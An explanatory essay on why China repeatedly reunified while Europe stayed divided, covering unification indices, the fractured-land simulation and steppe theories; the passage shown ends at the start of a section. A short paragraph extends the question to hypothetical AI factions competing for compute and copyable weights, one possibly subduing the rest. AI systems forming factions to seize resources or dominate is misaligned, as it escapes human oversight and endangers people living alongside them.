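# Why Europe Stayed Divided and China Reunited, and What Would Separate Rival AI Systems

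## The record of unity in China and division in Europe

Two thousand years ago, the Roman Empire and Han China dominated opposite ends of Eurasia and were similar in scale. After the Han dynasty collapsed, China was divided for most of the period from 220 to 589 CE. The Sui dynasty then reunited it, and other dynasties did the same after later collapses, until a republic replaced the last of them in 1911–12. In Europe, Germanic kingdoms had replaced the western half of the Roman Empire by about 500 CE, and no ruler since has held a large part of the continent for more than a few decades. Historians and economists have explained the contrast by terrain, farmland, nomadic neighbours, institutions, constant war and luck. Many of them care about the explanation because they believe that competition among European states helped to bring about the Industrial Revolution.

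China was united less continuously than its reputation suggests. One state ruled it for 1,142 of the 2,132 years between the first unification in 221 BCE and 1911, or 54 percent, according to a count by the economists Chiu Yu Ko and Tuan-Hwee Sng cited in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023). Fernández-Villaverde and his co-authors still consider this record of unity unparalleled in world history.

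The Stanford historian Walter Scheidel gives a higher figure in his book on why Rome never came back. In a passage quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Escape from Rome*, he finds a "unipolar or hegemonic political system" in East Asia for 68 percent of the years between 220 BCE and 1875, and a balanced system in Europe for 98 percent of the years from 1500 to 2000. The two percentages are not directly comparable because the first covers almost 2,100 years and the second only 500. The first also describes East Asia, a larger region than China. Scheidel adds that the balance held in Europe at any time after the mature Roman Empire, so a longer period would probably not change the comparison much.

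Population figures show the same contrast. In *Escape from Rome*, Scheidel estimates that Rome ruled more than 80 percent of all Europeans and that no later power ruled more than about 20 percent. In *Unified China and Divided Europe*, Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018) count fewer than 80 states that ruled all or part of China between the start of the common era and 1800. Europe had 37 states in 600, 61 in 900 and 114 in 1300, so it had more states in 1300 alone than China had in those eighteen centuries.

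### Terms and a measure

A polity is an organisation that holds a near-monopoly of force over a territory, a definition that Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues take from the sociologist Max Weber. Kingdoms, empires and city-states can all be polities. Fragmentation, which many authors call polycentrism, is the lasting division of a region among several independent polities. Hegemony means that one polity dominates a region and the others cannot balance it, even together. It is weaker than unity, since small independent neighbours may survive beside a hegemon. That is probably one reason Scheidel's 68 percent exceeds Ko and Sng's 54 percent.

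Counting polities alone can mislead, because Venice then weighs as much as France. Economists therefore borrow a measure of market concentration, the Herfindahl index, and apply it to territory. For a region with N polities, where polity i holds a share sᵢ of the land, the unification index is

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

If one polity holds all the land, H = 1² = 1. If five polities hold a fifth each, H = 5 × 0.2² = 0.2. Squaring gives large polities extra weight. Ten equal polities give an H of 0.1, but if one of the ten holds 91 percent of the land and the others hold 1 percent each, H is 0.83.

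### Why the counts disagree

The best-known difficulty in counting European states is the Holy Roman Empire, the loose union of central European territories under an emperor. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues would perhaps call it one polity under Otto I in the tenth century, but most likely not under Francis I in the eighteenth. Ko and colleagues mention that it may have contained as many as 1,000 sovereign states. Treating it as one state or as 1,000 greatly changes the count of states but has little effect on the index. If the empire covered a quarter of the region, it would add 0.25², or about 0.06, to H as a single polity and practically nothing as 1,000 equal fragments, so Europe looks fragmented either way.

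The comparison depends on where each region's borders are drawn. Ko and colleagues compare two agricultural zones of nearly equal size. One is "China proper", the 2.8 million square kilometres between the Great Wall, the Pacific, the southern rainforests and the western mountains. The other is Europe west of a line from St Petersburg to Trieste, which covers slightly more than 2.5 million square kilometres. The demographer John Hajnal used this line to mark off a distinct pattern of marriage. Scheidel compares much larger regions, a Europe of 10.18 million square kilometres and an East Asia of 11.84 million.

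The wider Europe includes Russia, whose effect on the index depends on whether one measures land or population. In the opening chapter of his book, Scheidel notes that in 1815 the Russian Empire ruled half of Europe's land but only a quarter of its people. Russia alone would raise Europe's index to at least 0.25 if measured by land, but would contribute only about 0.06 if measured by population. Hajnal's map excludes most of the empire. Scheidel uses population because he wants to know how empire shaped most people's lives, and he warns that his estimates are rough, especially for earlier periods. Ko and colleagues say that extending Europe to the Urals would not change their analysis.

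For China, the harder question is what counts as unified rule. Scheidel treats an empire as unified for as long as no openly independent polity has emerged inside it, a definition he calls fairly generous. Under it, provinces that warlords ran in the emperor's name still count as unified. The choice of definition affects how the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) is classified. Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2020), in an earlier set of slides titled *The Fractured Land Hypothesis*, list it among the major unifications of China. Because the Song faced large rival states to the north throughout, Chen and Ma (2022), in *States and Wars*, place it in a 364-year phase of fragmentation that began when the Tang dynasty fell in 907. The disagreement covers 167 years, or 8 percent of the imperial period.

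Chen and Ma also use a much larger map. They count every regime inside the Qing Empire's 1820 borders, which were among the widest any Chinese empire reached. They chose these borders to include all the states that contended for supremacy, and they state that the choice implies nothing about present or past national boundaries. They did not intend the map as a test of unity, and it would be a severe one, because by their account only the Yuan and Qing dynasties ruled more or less all of that land. Even the Qing completed their western conquests well after taking Beijing in 1644.

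| Standard for unity | Region and years | Share of years |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler over roughly the Qing borders of 1820 (upper limit, from the dates of Yuan and Qing rule) | China, 221 BCE–1911 | 17% |
| One state rules China, in Ko and Sng's count | China, 221 BCE–1911 | 54% |
| One authority between the Mongolian steppe and the South China Sea, as Ko and colleagues report it | China proper, 0–1800 | 56% |
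| One dominant power, in Scheidel's count | East Asia, 220 BCE–1875 | 68% |
| Sum of the founding and closing dates of the nine unifying dynasties listed in 2020 | China, 221 BCE–1911 | 78% |

The last row is too high because the list dates the Yuan from 1206, before the Mongols had conquered the south, and the Sui from 581, eight years before they finished reuniting the country. The two middle figures, which come from Ko and Sng, are hard to reconcile. The 56 percent represents 1,008 years, which leaves only 134 unified years for the two stretches outside the period 0–1800. Subtracting the Qing's roughly 111 years after 1800 leaves about 23 for the Qin dynasty and the first two centuries of the Han, which together ruled for more than 200 years. Either the two totals use different standards or one of them contains an error. The number is therefore reliable only as "a little over half."

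Chinese historians also disagree about how to measure unity. Their debate about years and borders has political weight because it easily becomes one about whether unity is good. In *The Great Unity Debate*, from Harvard's Fairbank Center, the historian Ge Zhaoguang points out that the size of "China" changed greatly between dynasties, from the relatively small Ming to the enormous Qing. In *Ge Jianxiong on unity and division in China's history*, Pekingnology's translation from a long 1999 essay, the Fudan University historian argues that the social ills of unified regimes do not come from unity itself.

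### Which region is the exception

The biologist turned historian Peter Turchin accepts the contrast but finds it overdrawn in *The Great Escape* (Turchin 2020), a review of Scheidel's book. He points out that the Carolingian Empire, Napoleonic France and the Third Reich each held a stretch of Europe comparable to a Chinese empire, though the last two did so only briefly, and that China was divided for three centuries after the Han. He sees the real difference in the trend, with periods of unity growing shorter and periods of division longer in Europe, while the reverse happened in China.

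Ko and Sng's total of 1,142 unified years gives an idea of how strong that trend was. The Mongols completed their conquest around 1280, and the Yuan, Ming and Qing dynasties then ruled almost without a break until 1911, for roughly 630 years. That leaves about 510 unified years in the fifteen centuries before 1280, or roughly a third of the time. Wars between dynasties would shift the figure somewhat, but China was still divided for more of that period than it was unified. An explanation that makes unity look inevitable from 221 BCE onward has to account for this.

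Turchin goes further in a blog post that Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues cite, claiming that Europe's fragmentation needs no special explanation and that the puzzle is China's early and persistent unification. Scheidel instead calls Europe the "genuine outlier", arguing that regions that once supported a very large empire usually did so again, as the Middle East and South Asia did, whereas Europe did so only once.

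Much of this dispute depends on which cases are compared. For example, Scheidel groups Southeast Asia with China, as a region where large states kept returning, while Turchin groups it with western Europe and southern India, as a region sheltered from the horse-riding nomads of the steppe, where large states did not keep returning. Turchin sets a threshold of one million square kilometres for what he calls a mega-empire, while Scheidel looks at the share of a region's population under its largest state. A kingdom can therefore dominate Southeast Asia by Scheidel's measure and still be too small for Turchin's.

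The two claims can both be true. Scheidel asks why an empire failed to return to a place that had already supported one, and on that question Europe is the unusual case. Turchin asks how often a region comes under one ruler at all, and there China stands out. Scheidel concedes much of Turchin's point when he concludes that Rome's success was a bigger anomaly than the later failures of empire in Europe. If he is right, Rome is the one exception to explain in Europe, which afterward returned to its usual state of division.

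### From geography to AI

Geography is the oldest explanation still in use. Ko and colleagues trace the idea that Europe owed its success to political division back to Montesquieu, who wrote in 1748. The 2020 slides trace the geographic explanation to David Hume, whose essays appeared in 1752 and who was among the writers who thought Europe's terrain unfavourable to the growth of early states. The best-known version is Jared Diamond's. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) he argued that mountains, forests and an indented coastline had split Europe into separate realms, while China had fewer such obstacles. This is now known as the "fractured land" argument. A decade before Diamond, the Harvard historian John King Fairbank had already written that China's terrain encouraged division. In a passage that Chen and Ma cite, he concluded that China's ancient unity was a triumph of human institutions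 over geography.

A similar question arises for artificial intelligence. An AI faction is one or more AI systems that act together for shared goals and compete with other such groups. If such factions came to exist, they would depend on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems, and on weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model and can be copied to other machines. Several factions might persist side by side, as states did in Europe, or one might absorb or subdue the rest, as happened in China. The outcome would matter a great deal to the people living alongside them. The historical works discussed above do not make this comparison, and the analogy holds only as far as the same mechanisms operate in both cases. One difference is that a copy of a model's weights can reach another continent over a network in hours, while an army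 had to walk across the Alps and be fed on the way.

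## The fractured-land hypothesis and its simulation

Jared Diamond summarized his geographic argument in a Prospect essay, *Disunity is strength* (1997), which begins with three observations about the map. First, Europe has two large islands close to the mainland, Britain and Ireland, and both kept their own languages and political independence for long periods. Taiwan and Hainan, the largest islands off China, are each less than half the size of Ireland, and Japan is more isolated from the continent than Britain is. Second, Europe's coastline is deeply indented. Diamond counts five peninsulas (Greece, Italy, Iberia, Denmark, and Norway with Sweden) that developed separate languages, peoples and governments, while on China's smoother coast only Korea gained separate importance. Third, the Alps, the Pyrenees, the Carpathians and the high mountains along Norway's border divide the European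 interior. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues consider this last observation the most important, and their summary of Diamond's work adds dense forests to the mountains.

Diamond also argues that China's most fertile valleys, those of the Yellow River and the Yangtze, merged early into a single core because both rivers are long and navigable and travel between them was fairly easy even before there were canals. A core is a compact, productive and defensible area from which a state can grow. Europe's Rhine and Danube are shorter and connect less of the continent, and its good land lies in scattered cores, none big enough to dominate the others for long. In his view, Europe's barriers were high enough to prevent unification but too low to stop technology and ideas from spreading.

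### The dispute over mountains

The economic historian Philip Hoffman objects that China is more mountainous than Europe. By his figures, as Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues report them, mountains cover more than 37 percent of modern China and little more than 10 percent of Europe. Modern China includes Tibet, but leaving it out hardly helps Diamond's case, since more than 33 percent of China proper lies above 1,000 metres, compared with around 6 percent of Europe.

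Others have raised similar doubts. The blogger Tanner Greer writes in *Geography and Chinese History* (The Scholar's Stage) that he once found the hypothesis very convincing but became less convinced as he learned more about China's past. A critique in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (P2P Foundation) argues that topography cannot explain Europe's division, because the North European Plain runs from Bordeaux through Germany and Poland to Russia without any serious obstacle to an army. Russian and German troops took Paris, and Polish and French troops took Moscow, but none of these conquests led to lasting unification.

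Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues reply that the amount of mountainous land matters less than where it lies. A mountain range along a country's frontier protects it from outsiders and leaves the interior open to whoever is strongest there, while a range of the same size through the middle can keep two states apart for centuries. The Alps and Pyrenees run through the middle of western Europe and separate Italy and Spain from France. China's roughest land lies in the south and west and does not cut through the Central Plain, the flat, fertile land around the lower Yellow River.

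This reply does not fully answer the point about the North European Plain, which has no mountains between France and Russia. The authors respond that the plain is long and open to invasion from several directions, and that over time France, Germany and Poland each developed on a different part of it. North China is more compact, and the Tibetan plateau and the Pacific protect its flanks.

To test whether such differences in shape and placement were large enough to matter, Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama, Lin and Sng built a simulation in which states grow and break up on a real map under the same rules everywhere. A map alone does not show how rough land must be to stop an army, or whether China's early rulers were simply luckier than Europe's.

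### The map and the clock

The model divides all land outside Antarctica into 65,641 hexagonal cells. Each has a radius of 28 kilometres, about the distance a healthy adult walks in a day, and an area of roughly 2,000 square kilometres. The cells are this size because a simple Bronze Age polity could watch over and defend about that much land. China proper has 1,415 cells, and Europe west of Hajnal's line has 1,285. These two labels are used only to report results and don't affect the simulation.

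Every cell starts as an independent polity in 1000 BCE, when many Bronze Age states had collapsed and Eurasia was almost entirely fragmented. The simulation runs for 500 periods of five years and ends in 1500 CE, as ocean voyages were beginning to connect the continents.

Each cell's productivity is the number of calories that the best cereal available on its continent before Columbus could yield there. At the start, the model multiplies this figure by the share of the cell that is river-deposited soil, because early farmers could work such soil with primitive tools. Productivity then grows to its full value by 1500. Each cell also has measures of heat, cold and ruggedness. Ruggedness is the standard deviation of elevation inside the cell, so a high but level plateau counts as flat, although Hoffman's 1,000-metre threshold would count it as high ground.

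### Wars and the contest function

In each period, a cell gets into a border conflict with a probability proportional to its productivity, on the reasoning that neighbours want rich land more. The richest cell in the data has a conflict in every period, and a cell half as productive has one every two periods on average. The opponent is usually one of the six adjacent cells, and richer neighbours are more likely to be picked. If one neighbour has a productivity of 0.5 and the other five have 0.1 each, the rich neighbour is the opponent half the time.

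Nothing changes if one polity already holds both cells. Otherwise there is a war, and the winner takes the loser's cell but not the rest of its territory. A contest function, a formula that turns the resources of two rivals into each one's chance of winning, determines the result. Polity i defeats polity j with probability

P(i wins) = Yᵢ / [(Yᵢ + Yⱼ) × (1 + T)]

Yᵢ and Yⱼ are the total productivity of the cells each polity holds. T, the obstacle value, adds up the effects of ruggedness, heat and cold in the harsher of the two disputed cells. The war ends without a winner with probability T / (1 + T). On flat land with a mild climate, T is 0, so every war has a winner, and a polity's chance of winning is its share of the two rivals' combined productivity.

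The authors scaled T so that a cell at the 90th percentile of ruggedness has a value of 2. They based this on Dupuy's 1979 statistics on past battles, which suggest that defence multiplies a force's strength by 1.3 and that bad terrain or weather multiplies it by another 1.5. The product is 1.95, so a defender in such a place is about twice as strong as an attacker with an equal force.

| Rivals and place | Stronger side wins | Weaker side wins | No winner |
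|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, flat land | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Equal, very rugged land (T = 2) | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| Four to one, flat land | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Four to one, very rugged land | 27% | 7% | 67% |
| Four to one, flat land, three of the four units overseas | 67% | 33% | 0% |

Equal rivals in very rugged land thus each win one war in six and draw two in three. A polity four times as strong as its rival wins 80 percent of wars on flat land but only about 27 percent in very rugged land, though it still wins four times as often as the rival. Rough terrain therefore slows the stronger polity's conquests by a factor of three without improving the weaker polity's odds against it.

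### Seas and secession

The sea works differently because it reduces both how often rivals fight and how much force they can bring. A coastal cell can fight cells up to six cells (about 330 kilometres) away over water, but each sea side produces only a tenth as many conflicts as a land side. For example, a cell at the tip of a peninsula may have land on one side and water on the other five. In a period when an inland cell would certainly have a conflict, this cell has a 1/6 probability of a conflict by land and a 5/6 × 0.1, or 1/12, probability of one by sea. It therefore fights a quarter as often as an equally productive inland cell, which is how the model represents Diamond's point about indented coasts.

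Distance over water also weakens reinforcement. If a polity holds land on both sides of a strait, only a third of the resources on the far side count in a war. Suppose three of the stronger polity's four units in the table lie overseas. It then fights with two units, the one at home plus a third of the other three, and its chance of winning on flat land falls from 80 to about 67 percent. Unlike rough terrain, the strait improves the weaker side's odds.

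A barrier is anything that makes rivals meet less often, makes conquest fail more often, or makes reinforcement weaken over distance. In the model, mountains only make conquest fail more often, while seas make rivals meet less often and reinforcement weaken over distance.

States can also lose land without a war. A border cell secedes from its polity with probability

P(cell secedes) = β × T × B

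where T is the cell's own obstacle value, B is the number of border cells the polity has, and β is a very small constant. Long frontiers are costly under this rule. If a polity has 200 border cells with a T of 2, each has a 0.4 percent chance of leaving in a period, and the polity loses about 40 cells in 250 years. With 400 border cells it loses about 160, because doubling the border doubles both the number of cells that can leave and the chance that each one does. If a war or a secession cuts a polity into separate pieces, each piece becomes independent, unless only a short stretch of sea lies between them.

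| Parameter | What it controls | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | How often a cell of given productivity has a conflict | 1 divided by the highest productivity | The richest cell has one every period |
| α_sea | Conflicts across water relative to conflicts on land | 0.1 | About 10% of the historical battles on Wikipedia were sea battles |
| σ | Share of overseas resources that count in a war | 0.33 | Dupuy's battle statistics |
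| θ_rugged | How often rough terrain leads to a draw | T = 2 at the 90th percentile | Dupuy's battle statistics |
| θ_hot, θ_cold | How often heat and cold lead to a draw | T = 2 at the 90th percentile | Same standard as for ruggedness |
| β | How easily border cells secede | 0.00001 | Deliberately low |

Some of the evidence for these values is weak, especially the count of sea battles on Wikipedia, but the authors found that changing α_sea makes no material difference to their results. They kept β low so that secession would not be the main cause of European division in the model. Even at this value, a polity that held all of Europe would have to gain about 90 cells every 250 years to make up for secessions, while one that held all of China would need about 22. Europe's figure is higher because its long coastline tends to give states there awkward shapes. The authors did not adjust any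 of the values to make the model reproduce the borders of 1500, which makes its results more credible.

### What happens in the simulation

Wars and secessions in the model depend on chance, so Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues ran it 30 times and averaged the unification index for each region. China's index passes 0.5 after about 300 periods, or around 500 CE, and approaches 1 by the end. Europe's index stays as low as 0.2, the value for five equal polities.

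In one representative run, power consolidates in northern China by 750 BCE, while Europe still has no large state. By 500 CE one state holds all of northern China but not yet the whole south, and states roughly resembling Spain and France have formed in western Europe. By 1500 the Chinese state has expanded towards Vietnam and Yunnan, while Europe has a nearly united Iberia, a larger France, and separate states in the positions of England, Scotland and Ireland. Several middle-sized states emerge in Europe at about the same time, and the size gap between the largest and the fifth-largest is always far smaller than in China.

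The simulated timing fits Chinese history only loosely. The Qin dynasty unified China in 221 BCE, about seven centuries before the average run reaches an index of 0.5. The authors point out that much of the south was still outside Chinese control then, and that Yunnan officially joined the empire only in 1276. The index partly supports their argument, because an empire with two-thirds of the land contributes only about 0.44 and its smaller neighbours add little. The index's slow rise in the simulation also matches the historical trend towards longer periods of unity.

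The baseline model has no dynastic collapses, so it can't show why China repeatedly recovered from them, which is half of the puzzle. An extension therefore adds random crises. Some strike every polity at once, as the Little Ice Age did, and others strike a single regime, as the An Lushan rebellion of 755–763 struck the Tang. In this version, China alternates between long periods of unity and periods of division, much as it did in reality. A single state sometimes dominates Europe briefly, but Europe never unifies completely. China also remains more prone to unify than Europe when the simulation is rerun from other starting maps.

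The simulated Chinese empires start roughly where the real ones did. In the baseline, they all grow from three adjoining lowlands: the Central Plain, the Jianghan Plain on the middle Yangtze and the Yangtze Delta. All ten dynasties that controlled most or all of China proper originated north of the Yangtze. The match is imperfect, because Qin, the first unifier, came from the Guanzhong Plain in the northwest. That plain produces an empire only when the model includes the steppe and the deep, easily worked loess soils near the Yellow River.

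### Removing the barriers and the rich land

"The Fractured-Land Hypothesis" tests four variants of its model to find which features of the land produce the contrast. The first removes the effects of heat and cold on war but keeps mountains and seas, the barriers Diamond emphasised. China still unifies faster, although Europe ends up more unified than in the baseline. This variant is a good test of Hoffman's objection because the median Chinese cell then has an obstacle value of 0.95, compared with only 0.56 for the median European cell. Wars in the typical Chinese cell therefore end without a winner nearly half the time, compared with a little over a third in Europe. Since China unifies faster anyway, total ruggedness cannot explain the contrast, as Hoffman says, but the location of rugged land might.

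The second variant removes all obstacles. Terrain and climate no longer cause draws, wars across the sea are as common as wars on land, and overseas resources arrive in full. China still unifies first because its most productive land is more compact than Europe's. Europe reaches a similar level of unification a few centuries later, when an empire from Eastern Europe conquers the West.

The third variant keeps the obstacles but gives every cell the same productivity of 0.5, and the result is almost the same as the baseline. The fourth removes the obstacles and also makes the land uniform. China and Europe unify at a comparable pace only in this variant.

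Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues conclude that topography alone is sufficient but not necessary to explain both outcomes. The uniform-land variant supports "sufficient", since barriers alone reproduce the full contrast. The evidence for "not necessary" is weaker. When the simulation kept only the differences in land quality, Europe still unified, though late. Concentrated farmland can explain why China unified first, but not why Europe stayed divided for the fifteen centuries after Rome. In this model, lasting division requires something that keeps conquests from accumulating.

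The "no obstacles" variant sets T to 0 everywhere, which removes secession as well as barriers because the chance of secession is a multiple of T. So the variant cannot show whether barriers or secession kept Europe divided. The distinction matters because barriers only slow conquest. If polities can take land from each other indefinitely and few new ones form, one will probably end up with nearly everything eventually. Permanent division may therefore need a steady supply of new states as well as mountains and seas.

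### Robustness checks

"The Fractured-Land Hypothesis" also tests whether its main finding depends on the choice of data. With a different index of cropland suitability, China finished unifying somewhat earlier and Europe consolidated even more slowly. When an estimate of land use in 1000 BCE replaced river-deposited soil, China unified faster still. Other checks used historical population estimates, a newer soil database and temperatures from the 1960s, and China was well ahead of Europe every time.

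They also changed the rules of war. In one version, a cell's owner attacks the neighbour that offers the highest expected gain, and in another every neighbour is equally likely to be the opponent. In two others, rough ground reduces the resources that polities can bring to the front. The more demanding of these two finds the easiest route from every cell to the battlefield and reduces the cell's contribution according to how rugged that route is. None of these changes altered the ranking.

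China also remained more prone to unify than Europe under large changes in the parameters. The authors set the strength of terrain and climate to every whole number from 0 to 8, where the baseline is 2. Both regions became less unified as it rose, but China showed the stronger tendency to unify at every setting. They also varied the secession rate from a tenth to ten times its normal value. At ten times the rate, Europe consolidates extremely slowly, while China still reaches a high degree of unity by 1500, even though its polities also lose cells ten times as easily.

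Rivers mattered less in the simulation than Diamond's argument suggests. One version of the model made conquest easier between cells on the same river and harder between a river cell and one away from it, since rivers carry supplies but also stop armies at their banks. With this change, China unified slightly more slowly. The Yellow River may still have mattered through the soil it deposited, which the model counts as productivity, but the result gives little support to the idea that rivers unified China as transport routes.

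The authors also added the steppe, first as a route that eased movement and gave steppe peoples a military advantage, and then as poor grazing land. Each change slightly sped up Chinese unification and left Europe divided. Their preferred version combines these additions with rivers, loess, and the effects of disease and cold on production, and gives roughly the same result as the baseline.

These checks show that the result does not depend on one dataset or one parameter value. They tell us much less about the basic structure of the model, because nearly all keep the same contest function and leave out planning by rulers.

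### What the model leaves out

The contest function assumes that larger polities are more likely to win. On flat land, a polity of ten equal cells beats a single-cell neighbour 91 percent of the time, and a hundred-cell polity does so 99 percent of the time, so each conquest makes the next one easier. The model can show why this process ran faster in China than in Europe, but not that size really brought victory at this rate, because the authors assumed that rate. They defend the assumption with the example of Estonia in 1939, which was richer per person than the Soviet Union but could do almost nothing to resist annexation.

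Scott Abramson argues that prosperity made small states such as Venice and the Dutch Republic stronger in war than their size would suggest, and allowed them to survive for centuries. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues cite his research and expect that including this effect would strengthen their results, since division would then help to preserve itself. That seems plausible for Europe, but the effect also means that total farmland was a poor measure of military strength in some of the places where European division lasted longest.

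For the same reason, the model gives no advantage to a state that taxes or recruits better than its neighbours. Qin introduced conscription, large irrigation projects and land registration before it conquered its rivals. The authors reply in a footnote that other warring states tried the same reforms. That weakens the case that reform caused Qin's victory, but it does not show that all the states carried them out equally well.

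Military technology does not change in the model either. The authors justify this by saying there is little evidence that past innovations favoured one kind of terrain over another. This may hold for much of the period before 1500, but it would be hard to maintain afterwards, because the authors explain that larger ships and better guns made conquest across oceans possible. The simulation stops in 1500, so it cannot explain why Europe remained divided during the following centuries, when water was becoming less of an obstacle. It also leaves out the mechanism in Hoffman's theory, in which constant war drove military innovation. The authors say their results do not need that mechanism, although it could work together with theirs.

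The simulation's rules also don't allow some of history's largest conquests, because a war transfers only one cell at a time. The Arab armies, for example, took the whole Sasanian Empire between 642 and 651. The baseline simulation produces nothing like the Mongol Empire or the Roman Empire, and it predicts large states in parts of Africa and the Americas where none existed. The authors accept these mismatches because they want to reproduce general patterns of state size and do not expect to predict particular empires.

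The model's most serious omission is probably strategy. Its polities do not plan a series of conquests, invest in their armies, marry into each other's ruling families or form alliances. Real rulers could respond to a growing power by joining others against it (balancing) or by joining it (bandwagoning). Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues believe that geography influenced this choice too. Europe had several cores of similar size, so opponents of Louis XIV or Napoleon always had someone left to ally with. In China, once one state controlled the northern plain, its rivals had no comparable base from which to resist. During the Three Kingdoms period (220–280), the southern states of Wu and Shu allied against Wei in the north, but only until Wei recovered its strength.

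The authors therefore argue that in China, balancing was probably never a feasible Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no ruler could do better by changing course alone. If they are right, adding alliances to the model would widen the gap between the two regions. Their argument depends on the view that a state with the northern plain was too strong for any coalition, which is disputed. They have not simulated alliances because even minimal strategic thinking would have made the simulations too complex to run with current computing power.

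## The steppe frontier as a cause of Chinese unity

The Eurasian steppe is a belt of grassland that runs about 7,000 kilometres from Manchuria to southern Romania. For most of China's history, mounted herders from the eastern steppe raided the farmers to their south, extorted goods from them or conquered them. Many historians believe this pressure helped unify China. Turchin goes further and denies that terrain helps explain the contrast with Europe at all.

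In his review of Scheidel's book, Turchin points out that the area around Xi'an, the base of Qin and several later unifiers, lies behind mountains. China's main rivers flow from west to east, so moving bulk goods between north and south was hard until a unified state built the Grand Canal. Europe's inland seas, by contrast, often connected places. Rome could feed its roughly one million inhabitants only with grain shipped from North Africa and Egypt. Scheidel gives terrain more weight than Turchin does, but he too considers the steppe arguably the more powerful factor.

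### How herders and farmers enlarged each other's states

Herders learned to ride around 1000 BCE and became formidable soldiers. They had plenty of horses, could shoot from the saddle, and all their adult men fought. But a nomad ruler could not easily finance a large state from his own people, because livestock doesn't store like grain and herders could move away to avoid taxes. The anthropologist Thomas Barfield argued that nomad leaders therefore lived off farming societies, through raids, tribute or trade on forced terms. A large farming empire had more to take but was harder to threaten, so the tribes had to combine. On this view, nomad confederations grew in proportion to the farming states beside them.

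Turchin added the reverse effect. A large confederation could overwhelm a small farming state, so farming states near the steppe had to grow or combine as well. Growth on one side of the frontier led to growth on the other, and he calls the resulting pairs "mirror empires". His examples include the Xiongnu confederation beside the Qin and Han dynasties, and the Turks beside the Sui and Tang. The pattern did not always hold. The Mongols, for example, conquered the Song instead of living off them.

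Farming states could rarely end the nomadic threat by winning a war. Ko and colleagues explain that the steppe had no towns to capture and that defeated nomads could retreat with their herds almost without limit. Turchin thinks guns were not much use against them either. China could not remove the threat for good until Russia's expansion in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries cut off the nomads' retreat. Until then it needed a permanent defence, whose cost is central to Ko and colleagues' argument.

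### Where the large empires arose

If nomads made farming states larger, large empires should cluster near the steppe. Turchin (2009) checked this in *A theory for formation of large empires* by listing every state that controlled at least one million square kilometres at its peak between 3000 BCE and 1800 CE. He found more than 60, and over 90 percent of them arose inside or next to the arid belt from the Sahara to the Gobi.

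In China, Turchin counts fifteen unifications, some of them partial, and fourteen began in the north. Eight came from the northwest, mostly from the Wei River valley around Xi'an, three from the north-central region along the Yellow River, and three from the northeast. The only exception was the Ming, who took power around 1368. Nearly all the capitals were also in the north, although the economic centre had moved to the Yangtze valley by about 1000 CE. If rich farmland were enough to produce an empire, the south should have produced more of them.

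The worldwide figure of 90 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the wide arid belt includes Egypt and the Middle East. Farming and states there are among the oldest in the world, so a long history of agriculture could explain part of the pattern. *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe* (Currie, Turchin and colleagues, 2020) later tested several factors statistically and found that both factors in its title help predict where large societies developed. The survey that produced the 90 percent figure also begins two thousand years before mounted archers existed, so they cannot have caused its earliest empires.

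The survey also counts empires inconsistently. Book and Sword's blog post *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera’s Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) notes that the survey treats the Roman and Byzantine empires as a single case but counts each Chinese or Mongol dynasty separately, which raises the total for East Asia. A threshold based on area probably also favours states beside deserts and grasslands, since they could add a lot of land with few people on it.

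The northern origin of China's unifiers does not depend on that threshold, but it has another possible explanation. According to some Chinese historians Turchin mentions, the Xi'an region unified the country because its mountain passes made it a safe base for expansion. Because the region was both close to the nomads and easy to defend, the list of unifications cannot show which mattered more.

### Simulating warfare that spreads from the steppe

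*War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) turns the theory into a simulation of Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. States in the model can gain or lose "ultrasocial" traits, which stand for the norms and institutions that let large numbers of strangers cooperate. These traits are hard to maintain, so they spread mainly where war is intense and states without them tend to be conquered. Military technology spreads outward from the steppe, so war intensifies there first, and large states follow.

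The simulation accounted for up to 65 percent of the variation from place to place in how much large farming states were present over the 3,000 years. It fit much worse when the researchers left out the spread of military technology. In this model, then, the steppe strongly influences where large states form.

Bennett (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, identifies several faults in the model. It starts steppe pressure in 1500 BCE along the whole length of the grassland, centuries before cavalry existed. It produces thousands of tiny, short-lived states that do not appear in the historical record. It also misses the sudden growth in the size of the largest states after 600 BCE, the change the theory should explain best. An earlier model of Bennett's had no nomads and simply doubled every state's military efficiency in 700 BCE, yet it accounted for 60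 percent of the variation. A good fit to the map therefore does not prove that the steppe was the cause.

Bennett's newer simulation explicitly includes the nomads. In it, herders near the Black and Caspian Seas invent cavalry in 1000 BCE, and cavalry spreads to every tribe over the next 500 years. A tribe with cavalry can extort farming states up to 200 kilometres away. Once the states within its reach hold about six million people, tribes form a confederation that can extort states up to 550 kilometres away. A farming state that faces a militarily more efficient rival gradually becomes more efficient itself, which lets it supply armies farther from home and grow. Its neighbours then have to catch up, so the effect spreads to places that nomads never reach.

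Over 32 runs, this model accounted for 73 percent of the variation, including where the nomad confederations were. Its largest states quadrupled in size within about 200 years of 600 BCE, as they did historically. Some of the fit comes from tuning, since Bennett chose the six-million threshold partly to match the date of the first known confederation.

Two of its results don't fit the steppe theory well. In East Asia, the first confederation forms around 200 BCE, about two decades after Qin unified China in 221 BCE, so there was not yet a great nomad empire to force the kingdoms together. Smaller raids could still have pushed the northern kingdoms to strengthen themselves, and the three that bordered the steppe, Qin, Zhao and Yan, did build long walls before unification.

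The simulation also produces a few very large states in Europe after 500 CE, much like those in East Asia, when Europe actually had many smaller ones. Bennett concludes that the model needs to include another difference between the regions. His simulation supports the claim that nomads made states larger, but it does not explain why Europe stayed divided.

### One army or several

Ko, Koyama and Sng attribute Europe's division to how many sides its threats came from. China faced a severe threat from the north and little danger elsewhere, while Europe faced weaker enemies from several directions. They use a model to work out which political arrangement can pay for its own defence.

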